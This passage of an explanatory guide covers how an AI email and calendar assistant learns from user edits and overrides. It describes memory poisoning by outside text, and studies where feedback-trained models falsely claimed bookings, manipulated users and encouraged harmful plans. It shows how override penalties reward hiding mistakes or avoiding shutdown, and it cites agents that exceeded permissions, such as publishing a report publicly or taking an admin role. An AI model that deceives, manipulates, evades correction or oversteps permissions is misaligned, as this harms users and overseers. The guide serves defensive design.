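A note may not be enough, however. Li and colleagues found that when users' preferences differed by context or had changed, most of their agents' wrong choices matched the model's default behavior. They attribute these defaults to training for an average user, but did not test that explanation. When told the user's true preference, the models almost always selected it, but for five preferences, including terse replies, only 59% of the answers then followed the preference well. One model chose to hide its reasoning but still added a section with three reasons.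 For something as easy to detect as a banned phrase, an automatic check like those in TellOnce is safer than a note.

The model also reverts to its default behavior when the assistant stores a correction but doesn't retrieve it. One simulated user had objected to a reminder the agent sent unprompted. At the next similar decision, one memory system retrieved the reminder without the objection, and the agent chose to send reminders freely. An assistant should store a correction together with the action it corrects, so that a search can't return one without the other.

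### The words came from someone else

Suppose a colleague with access to the user's drafts replaces "Hi Anna" with "Dear Ms Berg", and the user sends the email. An assistant that only compares its draft with the sent version will attribute the change to the user. Signs of this mistake are that all the edits supporting the inferred preference date from days when the user was away, or that the user removes the formal greeting from drafts no colleague has touched. The assistant can avoid the mistake by learning only from changes logged as the user's own. The formal greeting may still suit joint correspondence, so a separate rule for shared drafts can make sense.

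Text from outside the organisation is more dangerous. A supplier writes, "As you always prefer, we have booked the first slot on Monday," and the assistant stores this as the user's preference. The supplier may be careless or trying to influence the assistant. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes the deliberate version, in which an email agent stores misleading content from a sender and later acts on it while carrying out an innocent request. In tests reported in *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), outside documents and web pages led assistants to store invented facts about their users in up to 99.8% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi K2.6.

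*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that ordinary defences against instructions hidden in incoming text don't solve the problem, because a false entry persists and agents later retrieve it without verifying where it came from. No action by the user produced the false entry, so the developer can find it only if each entry includes its origin. If the assistant saves the supplier's sentence at all, it should save it as something the supplier wrote. Only the user's own messages and corrections should create preferences, and nothing in an incoming email should create a permission. If a false entry is saved, someone has to delete it directly from the stored notes.

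### When the user's own edit is a mistake

Even an edit that the user did make can be wrong. *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studies this with SWE-Touch, a benchmark in which a simulated user changes the code while an agent is repairing it. For each of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real software faults, a language model wrote a plausible change that conflicts with the repair, averaging seven lines. For most of these changes, the researchers confirmed that even the correct repair fails the tests when the user's change is in place.

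When the agent reaches the relevant code, the system applies the change and the simulated user sends a message explaining it. This can happen up to three times. The user believes the change is right, and by the third message insists that the agent stop reverting it.

When the user made conflicting changes, the average share of solved tasks across nine models fell by 7.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5 lost 1.3 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. Counting each model's attempts at a task together, the models lost 215 tasks they had solved when working alone and gained 71 they had not. Interruption alone doesn't explain the losses, because the average for seven of the models fell by only 0.1 points when the user made a small helpful change, compared with 7.2 after conflicting changes.

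Tan and colleagues then examined the 526 runs that failed on tasks the same model had solved alone. In 63.3% of them, the user's conflicting change was still active at the end. This figure covers only failed runs, so it doesn't mean that agents usually keep mistaken edits. It also doesn't show that they kept them out of deference. In a smaller test with four models, the change lowered scores by an average of 4.3 points without any message and 4.6 points with the insistent messages, which suggests that agents often failed to notice the conflict. Agents that did notice and obeyed were following the user's latest instruction, but the benchmark still counts that as a failure.

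Overruling the user is also risky. The user's change survived in only 17.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's failed runs, but in 37.9% the agent had replaced it with something else that was wrong.

SWE-Touch tests how an agent handles an edit during one task. It does not test whether the agent learns lasting preferences, because there is no later task in which to apply them. An email assistant has to decide both how to respond to an edit now and whether to change future drafts because of it, and it should keep these decisions separate. If the user types the wrong date into a reply, the assistant has to decide whether to mention it before the email goes out. Even if it says nothing, it should not model future drafts on this one.

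### When to question an edit

People are entitled to odd preferences. A user who signs every email "Onwards!" doesn't have to explain why, and if the assistant questioned unusual edits, it would mostly bother people with uncommon tastes. The user also knows things the assistant can't see, so an edit that looks mistaken may reflect a phone call from that morning. On this view, the assistant should do as it is told and learn from the result.

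Users sometimes make mistakes they would want to hear about, which is a reason for an assistant not to stay silent. In SWE-Touch, the user's edit stops the repair they asked for from working, so an agent that accepts it without comment serves neither the user's taste nor their goal. Tan and colleagues conclude that agents should be trained neither to accept every edit nor to revert edits automatically, but they leave open how an agent should decide which edits to accept.

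A workable test is whether the assistant can name a fact that the user can check and that would probably make them undo the edit. The fact may come from the calendar ("15 May is a Friday"), a contract, a failed software test or the user's own earlier instruction. It must not depend on the assistant's idea of good style, so "This is less formal than usual" fails the test.

| User's edit | Fact that conflicts with it | What to do now | What to learn |
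|---|---|---|---|
| Signs off to a bank with "Onwards!" | None | Leave it | Evidence of a preferred sign-off |
| Changes "Thursday 14 May" to "Thursday 15 May" | 15 May is a Friday | Point it out | Nothing |
| Offers a client a call at 7 a.m. | The user asked for no calls before nine | Point it out | Perhaps an exception for this client, if the user keeps the time |
| Deletes the answer to a client's question | The question is in the client's email | Point it out | Nothing, unless the user explains |

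This test gives the user authority over taste and lets the assistant speak up about facts. It will miss some mistakes, such as a joke that will offend the client, because the joke conflicts with no record. Some developers may want an exception for serious harm to other people, but letting the assistant question tone in general would bring back the problem of the majority's taste.

The assistant should mention the conflict once, before the edit takes effect, and leave the user's version in place. If reading a warning takes 10 seconds and an unnoticed mistake wastes 10 minutes, a warning saves time on average whenever the chance of a mistake is above 10/600, or about 1.7%. In practice the threshold has to be much higher, because users who see 59 false alarms for every real mistake will stop reading the warnings, as they do with permission prompts. If users almost always keep their edits after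 a warning, the assistant is probably questioning their judgement more often than finding mistakes.

If the user takes back an edit after reading the warning, the assistant should not count that edit as evidence of a preference. An edit that the user keeps is better evidence than an ordinary one, because the user has considered the alternative, but it still doesn't show how far the preference extends. For example, a user who keeps the 7 a.m. call because the client is in Tokyo has not agreed to early calls with anyone else.

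## Why penalising overrides can teach an assistant to avoid them

When a user presses "stop" while the assistant is moving the week's meetings, the assistant gets some evidence about the user's preferences. The user also gets control, because the remaining meetings stay where they are. That control has to work even when the evidence is worthless, such as when the user presses "stop" by mistake or for a reason they couldn't explain.

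A developer who trains an assistant with rewards may want to treat each override as a failure and penalise it. The assistant can then get more reward by doing fewer things the user objects to, or by doing the same things in ways the user is less likely to override.

Suppose an action earns +1 if it stands and −1 if the user overrides it. Let u be the share of actions the user doesn't want and d the share of those that the user catches. If the user never overrides a wanted action, the average reward is

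(1 − u·d) − u·d = 1 − 2·u·d.

The table compares an attentive user with one who misses most mistakes. In both cases, 40% of the assistant's actions are unwanted. In the last row, a wanted action scores +1 for the user, an unwanted action that stands scores −1, and an unwanted action that the user reverses scores 0.

| | User catches 90% | User catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted actions that the user overrides | 36% | 8% |
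| Unwanted actions that stand | 4% | 32% |
| Average reward | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| Average value to the user | 0.56 | 0.28 |

The reward triples even though the value to the user halves. To earn a reward of 0.84 from the attentive user, the assistant would have to cut its unwanted actions from 40% to about 9%. That is much harder than becoming less noticeable.

Penalising overrides can teach an assistant to avoid them even if it has no plan to deceive anyone. Suppose it sometimes reports each invitation it declines separately and sometimes reports ten at once as "tidied your calendar". Users will reverse fewer declines when they are reported together, so training will make the vague report more common. Training would also favour finishing a job before the user can press "stop". Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits came from a similar incentive.

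### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

A system can learn to avoid interruptions even if nobody penalises them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it gets no reward. Outdoor work therefore earns 0.5 on average, ignoring the time it takes to go out, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The developer's reward was correct, but the robot learned from the interruptions as if they were part of the task.

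Leaving the interrupted attempts out of the training data is likely to introduce a bias of its own, as Cursor found when it discarded broken tool calls. Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, during which it follows a separate policy, such as standing still. They call a system safely interruptible if it still learns, in the long run, to behave as well as it could if nobody were going to interrupt it again.

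Two standard learning rules differ in this respect. Both estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and after each step they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the system actually takes next.

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over all actions available in s′, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

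Suppose finishing a rearrangement of the week's meetings is worth 10, being stopped halfway is worth 0, and the user stops the assistant half the time. Without discounting, Q-learning assigns starting the job a value of 10, because its target uses the best next action whether or not the assistant got to take it. Sarsa averages over what happened, so it assigns a value of 5. If leaving the calendar alone is worth 7, an assistant using Sarsa learns to leave it alone, while one using Q-learning keeps starting the job.

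Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa with a small change. When someone interrupts the system, the update uses an action drawn from the system's own policy instead of the one the interruption forced. They prove that this version and ordinary Q-learning are both safely interruptible.

The proof requires the system to keep trying every action in every state, and a button that always worked could prevent that. The system therefore ignores some presses, with a probability that shrinks towards zero over time. An email assistant that ignored even one press in fifty would be unacceptable. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether methods that adjust the policy directly can easily be made safe. Cursor uses one of these methods, policy gradient, for Tab.

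The bigger problem for an assistant that learns from corrections is that safe interruptibility assumes the developer has already specified the right reward. The user may have stopped the rearrangement because they didn't want their meetings moved, in which case a reward of 5 is more accurate than 10. Safe interruptibility protects the user's control by ignoring what an interruption reveals about their preferences.

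### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a situation in which the evidence gives a machine a reason to accept control. A robot wants to do what is most valuable to a person but is unsure what that is. It can act without giving the person a chance to intervene, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the person can allow the action or switch the robot off.

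Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

A person who judges perfectly allows the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e,

and the advantage of waiting disappears at e = 0.4. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, a robot that would otherwise act should wait if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 90% sure of its action should wait only for someone who errs less than 10% of the time.

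People who click through permission prompts are poor judges by this standard. With the approval rates from Anthropic's prompts and its experiment with testers, waiting would be worth about 2.4 in this example, barely more than acting immediately.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational person, and that it gains if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. For a person who makes mistakes, they derive the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative when its belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

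Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, and E[π′] is how steeply this probability rises, on average, as the action gets better. C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the person's judgement, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person's decisions were unrelated to the action's value.

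In this game, the robot loses only the chance to act when it is switched off. If it also receives a penalty c each time the person stops it, waiting for a person who never makes a mistake is worth 6 − 0.4c, while acting at once is still worth 2. The robot therefore does better to bypass that person when c is more than 10.

### Objections to the off-switch result

A developer can't solve the problem by making the assistant as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justified was more willing to wait but produced less value, and that it lost more value when it had more actions to choose from. They also warn that the result assumes the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could get the same information elsewhere, it might disable the switch, get the information, and then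 decide for itself.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers the person's preferences from all their orders so far and then does what it estimates is best. If its model of the person is right, the second robot does at least as well on average, and it does better, by disobeying, whenever the person sometimes gives bad orders. In simulations with ten possible actions, it obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person.

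The result reversed when the robot's model was missing something the person cared about. The robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that followed every order. Similarly, an email assistant with no concept of the user's projects might treat the restored Thursday review as a mistake and decline it again. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient and did no lasting harm. Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey the first ten orders while checking whether its model can account for them, and keep obeying if it can't. For now, they generally advise erring on the side of obedience.

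Later work has mostly narrowed the result. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that, under several models of imperfect human judgement, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reviews the objections, including Carey's argument that a robot designed to defer may still resist correction if it has wrong beliefs about the person's values or rationality. It also describes Christiano's more hopeful argument that training could plausibly make deference stable by rewarding it and penalising shutdown avoidance. Such training would penalise the assistant for evading an override, but never for receiving one.

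The game describes when an ideal decision-maker would accept an override, but it isn't a training method. A language model trained on rewards may not keep a calibrated estimate of what the user wants, and may act as if it were certain. A developer should therefore build the "stop" button in ordinary software that cuts off the assistant's calendar access, so that stopping doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

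### When interventions can serve as a reward

Penalising interventions has worked well in robotics. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives a robot a reward of −1 for the step just before a person intervenes and 0 for every other step. The person can take over for a few steps before handing control back. Through reinforcement learning, the robot learns to avoid the situations that led to interventions.

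RLIF is motivated by the argument that people often find it easier to spot a mistake than to correct it well. When a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, the car should learn to avoid getting into that situation, rather than learn to slam on the brakes. Methods that imitate the person's corrections are limited by how good those corrections are, whereas RLIF depends mainly on whether the person intervenes at the right moments.

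Luo and colleagues first tested this with simulated supervisors of varying skill. In the main version, the supervisor intervened about 95% of the time when its own action scored clearly higher than the robot's on a separate measure of quality, and about 5% of the time otherwise. In another version, it intervened at random. The table gives average scores across skill levels, where a reference expert scores 100.

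| Task | RLIF, interventions follow mistakes | RLIF, random interventions | Best imitation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen with a robot hand | 78 | 35 | 54 |
| Two-legged walking | 104 | 67 | 67 |
| One-legged hopping | 109 | 91 | 65 |

The advantage was largest with unskilled supervisors. On the hopping task, RLIF scored 108 with a supervisor whose own score was about 15. Results depended heavily on the timing of interventions, especially on the pen task, where RLIF did worse than imitation when interventions were random. Scores also fell when the supervisor used a less accurate measure of quality to decide when to intervene.

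A real robot arm with a human operator learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It succeeded every time after six rounds of practice, which took 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, and succeeded 95% of the time after seven rounds.

In these tests the operator watches throughout, sees mistakes as they happen, and intervenes mostly because of them. The robot can't move the peg while nobody is looking or describe a failed attempt as a success. In the toy case's terms, the robot can't change d, so it can earn more only by reducing u.

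An email assistant meets these conditions for only some of its work. Penalising heavily rewritten drafts is fairly safe if the user reads every draft before it is sent, although the penalty may still discourage the assistant from offering drafts. Penalising the assistant when the user restores an invitation is riskier, because the assistant acts while the user is away and the user learns what it did from a report the assistant writes.

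### What models learn from users' approval

Besides avoiding notice, an assistant may be able to influence its user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models in repeated rounds. In each round, the model talked to simulated users and learned from their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

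The booking test is closest to the running example. A user asks the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error. The user can't see the tool's output and tends to give a bad rating when the assistant reports the error. After training, the assistant often claimed to have made the booking. It also learned to raise doubts about the trip, such as concerns about the weather, so that the user would no longer want the ticket.

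In another test, simulated users asked for support with personal problems, and some gave high ratings when the model encouraged harmful plans. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from background information and encouraged their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. A developer looking at average results would hardly notice the problem, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change from the original model.

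The usual precautions only partly helped. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Williams and colleagues also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking test, this stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, and that behaviour is harder to detect.

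The users were simulated, and the largest model had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated reactions are unrealistic. This weakens the booking result less, because even a sensible user can't give a bad rating for an error they don't know about.

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a milder case with real users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The reward based on users' ratings was only one of several changes, some of which involved memory, and each had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

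OpenAI's checks before release did not include a test for flattery. It has since said that it will add one, and that it will block a release over problems with the model's behaviour even when users in A/B tests seem to like the model.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases agreement with users' false beliefs when agreeable answers are overrepresented among the highest-reward answers. Before training an email assistant, a developer could adapt this into a check by having the untrained model handle a few hundred requests in several ways and seeing whether vague reports and hard-to-notice actions get the highest rewards. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes RLUF, a system that Han and colleagues trained to predict positive reactions from real users. It improved results in live use,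 but its developers had to balance these gains against pressure towards reward hacking.

### Remedies and their costs

The table applies several remedies to the toy case, in which 40% of actions are unwanted. A remedy removes the incentive to go unnoticed if the average reward doesn't rise when the user catches fewer mistakes.

| Remedy | Reward if the user catches 90% | Reward if the user catches 20% | Main cost |
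|---|---|---|---|
| None: +1 if the action stands, −1 if overridden | 0.28 | 0.84 | Hidden mistakes pay |
| No penalty: +1 if it stands, 0 if overridden | 0.64 | 0.92 | Hidden mistakes still pay |
| Learn only from the content of corrections | No reward | No reward | Many overrides have no usable content |
| Independent review of a random sample | 0.20 | 0.20 | Reviewers' time and access to private mail |
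| Check outcomes the user might not notice | 0.20 | 0.20 | Slow, and covers facts better than taste |

The developer has to remove the penalty for overrides and also stop rewarding actions merely because the user left them alone. Otherwise, an overridden action still earns less than one that stands. Actions left alone are the assistant's most plentiful source of rewards, so it then needs another measure of success. Orseau and Armstrong's correction also needs such a measure, because it protects a reward that the developer has already specified.

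If the assistant learns only from the content of a correction, a user who cuts a reply to two sentences teaches it to write short replies without penalising it for being corrected. The assistant also gets no reward for hiding a mistake, although it learns nothing from the hidden mistake. This approach suits written notes and training on users' final texts. However, a user who presses "stop" and closes the laptop provides no content to learn from, and one who restores an invitation provides very little.

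Learning from the content of a correction can also weaken the user's control. A user who keeps deleting the assistant's reports of declined invitations probably wants fewer reports, but an assistant that stops sending them will also receive fewer overrides, because the user is less likely to notice what it declined. The assistant should ask the user before it stops reporting anything it does without approval.

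Independent review measures the assistant's mistakes directly. A reviewer checks a random sample of actions, whether or not the user corrected them, and only the reviewer's verdicts count towards the reward. The 0.20 in the table assumes the reviewer always recognises an unwanted action. If the assistant takes 100 actions a week for each user and a reviewer spends three minutes on each of five, review takes 15 minutes per user, or 2,500 hours a week for 10,000 users. The reviewer also has to read private mail and may not know that this user prefers to attend every project review.

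A language model could do the reviewing much more cheaply, but the assistant may then learn to satisfy the reviewer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that automated judges can train a model to agree with users when the judges' criteria for supportiveness or courtesy reward validating users and correcting them less. The reviewer also shouldn't rely on the assistant's explanation, because in Williams and colleagues' tests, models that had learned to do harm almost always justified it in their written reasoning as good for the user.

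The last remedy bases the reward on results that the developer can check even if the user never looks. For a booking, the assistant is rewarded only if the ticket is in the airline's system, so falsely reporting a booking earns nothing. For a declined invitation, the developer could check a week later whether the user attended the meeting anyway. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* proposes predicting several user behaviours over different periods instead of one positive reaction, which makes it easier to see which behaviour a model is exploiting. Results that the developer can check arrive late and have many causes, and no record shows whether a reply had the right tone. For matters of taste, the assistant can show the user a few randomly chosen actions each week and ask about them, though this takes some of the user's time.

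It is probably best for an email assistant to learn style from the content of edits, and to be rewarded for calendar actions based only on records and a small random review. Overrides can still alert the developer to a problem. If overrides become rarer while the review finds as many mistakes as before, the assistant has become harder to correct, and the developer should stop training it until they know why.

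## Safeguards for a new user's first weeks

The assistant is most likely to learn a wrong preference during onboarding, the first period of use, when it has little evidence about the user and the user has little experience with it. The mistake can last because it affects which proposals the user sees later.

When an assistant has little evidence about a user, it relies on what other people wanted. In the earlier calculation, a user who wants short replies to clients shortens a long draft with probability 0.8, and one who doesn't shortens it with probability 0.2. After one such edit, the probability that the user wants short replies is 0.31 if the assistant started from 0.1, but 0.86 if it started from 0.6. That starting value comes from other users, so at this point they influence the conclusion more than the new user does. After six such edits, both starting values lead to a probability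 above 0.99.

New users also experiment, and may shorten a draft just to see whether the assistant copies them, or click "yes" to find out what happens. If a third of early edits are experiments, and people shorten half of those drafts whatever they prefer, the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.7 and 0.3. Three edits then raise the assistant's estimate from 0.3 to only 0.84 instead of 0.96, and it needs five edits to reach about 0.96.

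A new user doesn't yet know how the assistant fails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports experiments in which people worked with an AI on tasks involving reviews, satellite images and birds. People who had read a description of the model's behaviour knew from the start how it tended to fail, while the others took time to notice. Those who had read the description were also more accurate from the beginning on the satellite and bird tasks. An email assistant could warn a new user that it sometimes mistakes a colleague's holiday for a scheduling conflict. *Toward a Unified Framework for Collaborative Design of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) points out that without such help, users can't make informed corrections and may be correcting the wrong interpretation.

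### Three stages

A developer can limit the damage by letting the assistant do less on its own at first. The procedure below treats each type of action separately, so an assistant may move internal meetings while it still only suggests which invitations to decline. The numbers are for declining colleagues' invitations and would differ for other actions.

| Stage | What the assistant does | Entry condition | Exit condition |
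|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposals only | Suggests which invitations to decline, and waits for an answer | The user is new, or has reset the assistant | The user has answered 20 proposals and rejected none as wrong |
| 2. Reversible actions with a delay | Shows the planned action, carries it out after four working hours, and offers a complete undo | The user has met the exit condition of stage 1 and granted permission | The user has reviewed 32 actions one by one and would have kept them all |
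| 3. Wider action with notice | Acts at once and lists every action in a daily report | The user has met the exit condition of stage 2 and granted a wider permission | The permission lapses after 90 days unless the user renews it |

If the user overrides two actions of the same type within a week, the assistant should go back one stage for that type. It should also go back one stage when the developer replaces the model, because the earlier record is of the old model's actions. Some users will never want more than proposals, and the assistant should accept that after asking once.

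Delaying the assistant's answer to a meeting invitation lets the user cancel it before the organiser sees it. If the user hasn't opened the notice about the answer when the delay ends, the assistant should leave the invitation unanswered. When the meeting is in an hour, there is no time for a delay, so the assistant should only propose an answer.

This gradual approach follows Microsoft's guidelines for human-AI interaction, which Zhao and Xu (2025) reproduce in *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* alongside those of other companies. The guidelines include limiting what a system does when the user's goal is unclear, making corrections easy, and adapting cautiously.

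### A complete undo

An assistant shouldn't leave the first stage until its undo works reliably. For *ECHO*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people who often make presentations with AI tools. Four feared that an AI edit would irreversibly damage a document they had worked hard on. Three described edits that had corrupted a diagram, an animation and a linked chart, which they had to rebuild. Participants therefore kept AI away from nearly finished documents. They wanted an undo that restores everything, because an ordinary Ctrl+Z might leave a document half rewritten. Ten interviews can't show how common this fear is, but an assistant that can't reliably undo its work will probably get few corrections on the documents people care about most.

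Fu and colleagues then built ECHO, a slide editor that shows the user a plan, waits for confirmation, and saves a snapshot of the file before each change. In a test on 11 real presentations, they applied and then undid batches of changes, some with several hundred operations, and every file came back byte-for-byte identical. In a trial with 14 people, users confirmed 81.3% of the plans but still used undo 1.7 times per task, so approving a plan does not make undo unnecessary. Users found ECHO less frustrating than PowerPoint with ChatGPT in a separate window, but the two setups differed in so many ways that undo may explain little of the difference in frustration.

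A calendar is harder to restore than a file. If the assistant moves six meetings to make room for a review, the undo has to restore all six, along with their rooms and reminders, and cancel any unsent messages about the change. A user who presses "stop" after the third meeting should be able to keep the partial change or restore the original week. After an undo, the assistant must also correct its own records so that it no longer counts the rearrangement as a success.

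### How much evidence is enough

Suppose the assistant has taken 100 actions and the user has overridden none of them. If each action has the same chance p of an override, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^100. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3.0%.

If a user overrides none of 100 actions, the override rate is, with 95% confidence, no higher than about 3%. One override would raise that bound to 4.7%, and two to 6.2%.

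But users override only the bad actions they notice. If they catch a share d, the developer has to divide the bound by d to get a bound on bad actions. Using the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught gives

3.0% / 0.136 ≈ 22%.

A spotless record over 100 actions is then compatible with more than one bad action in five.

The 13.6% comes from paid testers reviewing dangerous commands, so it only illustrates the problem. An email user may catch a much larger share of wrongly declined invitations, because organisers will ask why the user isn't coming, but almost no wrongly archived messages. The testers also had to stop mistakes before they happened, whereas users can only undo mistakes they notice afterwards. A developer can estimate d for each type of action by asking users to review a random sample of those actions. If the sample contains ten unwanted actions and users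 had already reversed four of them, d is about 0.4.

Whether 22% is too high depends on what mistakes cost. If a correct decline saves the user one minute and a wrong one costs ten, declining automatically is worthwhile on average when the share of unwanted actions, u, satisfies

(1 − u) × 1 > u × 10,

which means that u must be below 1/11, or 9.1%. A bound of 3% meets this condition, and one of 22% doesn't. If the user carefully reviews every action in the trial, 32 acceptable actions are enough to bring the bound below 9.1%. At a catch rate of 13.6%, it would take 241 actions without an override. Asking for reviews is therefore much quicker than waiting for complaints. At ten seconds each, 32 reviews take little more than five minutes, and the assistant can spread them over two weeks so that the user's attention doesn't flag.

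The first stage can use a looser threshold because a delay and an undo option make mistakes less harmful. If the user read 20 proposals and rejected none, the upper bound on their rejection rate is 14% at 95% confidence.

The developer should fix the length of a trial in advance and limit the number of attempts. An assistant whose actions are unwanted 9% of the time passes a 32-action trial about once in twenty attempts, so if it can try again every week, it will eventually pass by luck. The trial should also include the kinds of invitation the assistant will face later, because correctly declining 32 sales webinars is no evidence that it can handle invitations to project reviews.

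### Permissions that a good record can't earn

No number of successful trials should authorise the assistant to pay an invoice, delete files or write to people outside the organisation. A hundred accepted drafts show that the user liked them, but the user read each one before sending it. Sending later drafts automatically would remove that check.

Onboarding is also usually too short to show that an assistant is reliable enough when mistakes are expensive. If one wrong payment costs the user as much as 1,000 correct ones save, the share of wrong payments must be below about 0.1% for the savings to exceed the losses. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 carefully reviewed payments with no mistakes. Few people will make that many payments during onboarding, let alone review them.

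Ordinary software should store permissions separately from preferences, in a list that the model can read but not change. The user can add explicit permissions to the list, such as "confirm meeting times with existing clients without asking me". The assistant shouldn't treat this as permission to discuss prices with those clients, even if the user has accepted many of its drafts about prices.

Claude Code has a comparable barrier. Anthropic designed its automatic check never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The company also describes two cases from its own work in which an agent exceeded its permissions while pursuing a legitimate request. In one, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site.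 In the other, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The check stopped both actions. Better knowledge of the users' preferences would not have replaced the check, because they had already told the agent what they wanted.

### How one click becomes a standing permission

Explicit permissions can also go wrong, because one early click may authorise actions for months. Claude Code users who tire of approving commands can write a standing rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. They can also click "don't ask again" or bypass the prompts altogether. Anthropic published these figures in August 2026, from data for June:

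| What users had done | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users who had written a standing rule for shell commands | 49.5% |
| Allowed any shell command | 5% |
| Allowed any program in a language such as Python | 43% |
| Bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that began with prompts bypassed | 25% |

A rule that allows any Python program is almost as broad as one that allows any command, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, as they appear to be, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one with practically no limits. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

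For example, a new user who wants the agent to run one small script might answer the same prompt three times in the first hour, then allow Python permanently. Six months later, the same rule would let the agent run a script that empties a folder without asking. Anthropic doesn't report when users wrote their rules, so the figures don't show how many date from the first weeks. But in June, Claude Code still asked new users to approve commands by default, which gave them a reason to write a rule early.

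Auto mode ignores the broadest rules but leaves them in the settings file, so they take effect again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Someone who leaves auto mode to check commands more carefully may therefore see no prompt for the commands they wanted to check.

An email assistant can reduce this risk by making "allow once" the default answer and giving longer permissions an end date. Before the user grants a lasting permission, the assistant should show what it covers: "Last month, this would have declined 14 invitations, including two from your manager." Microsoft's *HAX Design Library*, a collection of ways to apply the company's guidelines, includes a pattern for explaining the consequences of a choice before the user makes it, and another for reminding users of a past choice and its consequences and having them reconfirm it. The 90-day limit in the third stage makes that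 reminder automatic.

### More prompts or automatic checks

There is a good case for asking new users for approval more often. Only the user knows whether they want to attend a particular meeting, and the assistant can learn about their preferences from each refusal. Requests for approval also keep a person responsible for what happens. The main objection is that people stop reading the requests when they get too many.

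In Anthropic's tester experiment, adding prompts to an automatic check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the automatic check, but less strongly than the experiment does, because flagged sessions aren't a random sample, a model graded the harm, and people who choose auto mode may give the agent different work. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the check with synthetic attacks. The check missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

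Another objection to the whole staged approach is that keeping an assistant to proposals for several weeks may waste some of what it can do. The Decoder reports that Anthropic sees a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. This is a real drawback for a developer whose users expect results on the first day. However, the stages are there because the assistant doesn't know the user, and a more capable model starts with the same lack of evidence.

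An automatic check needs no knowledge of a new user, so it works from the first day, but it doesn't reveal what the user prefers. A developer should run the check on every action from the start and use prompts only to ask about preferences. One prompt about a plan for the whole week is better than six separate prompts, since users examine plans much more critically.

### Keeping early lessons provisional

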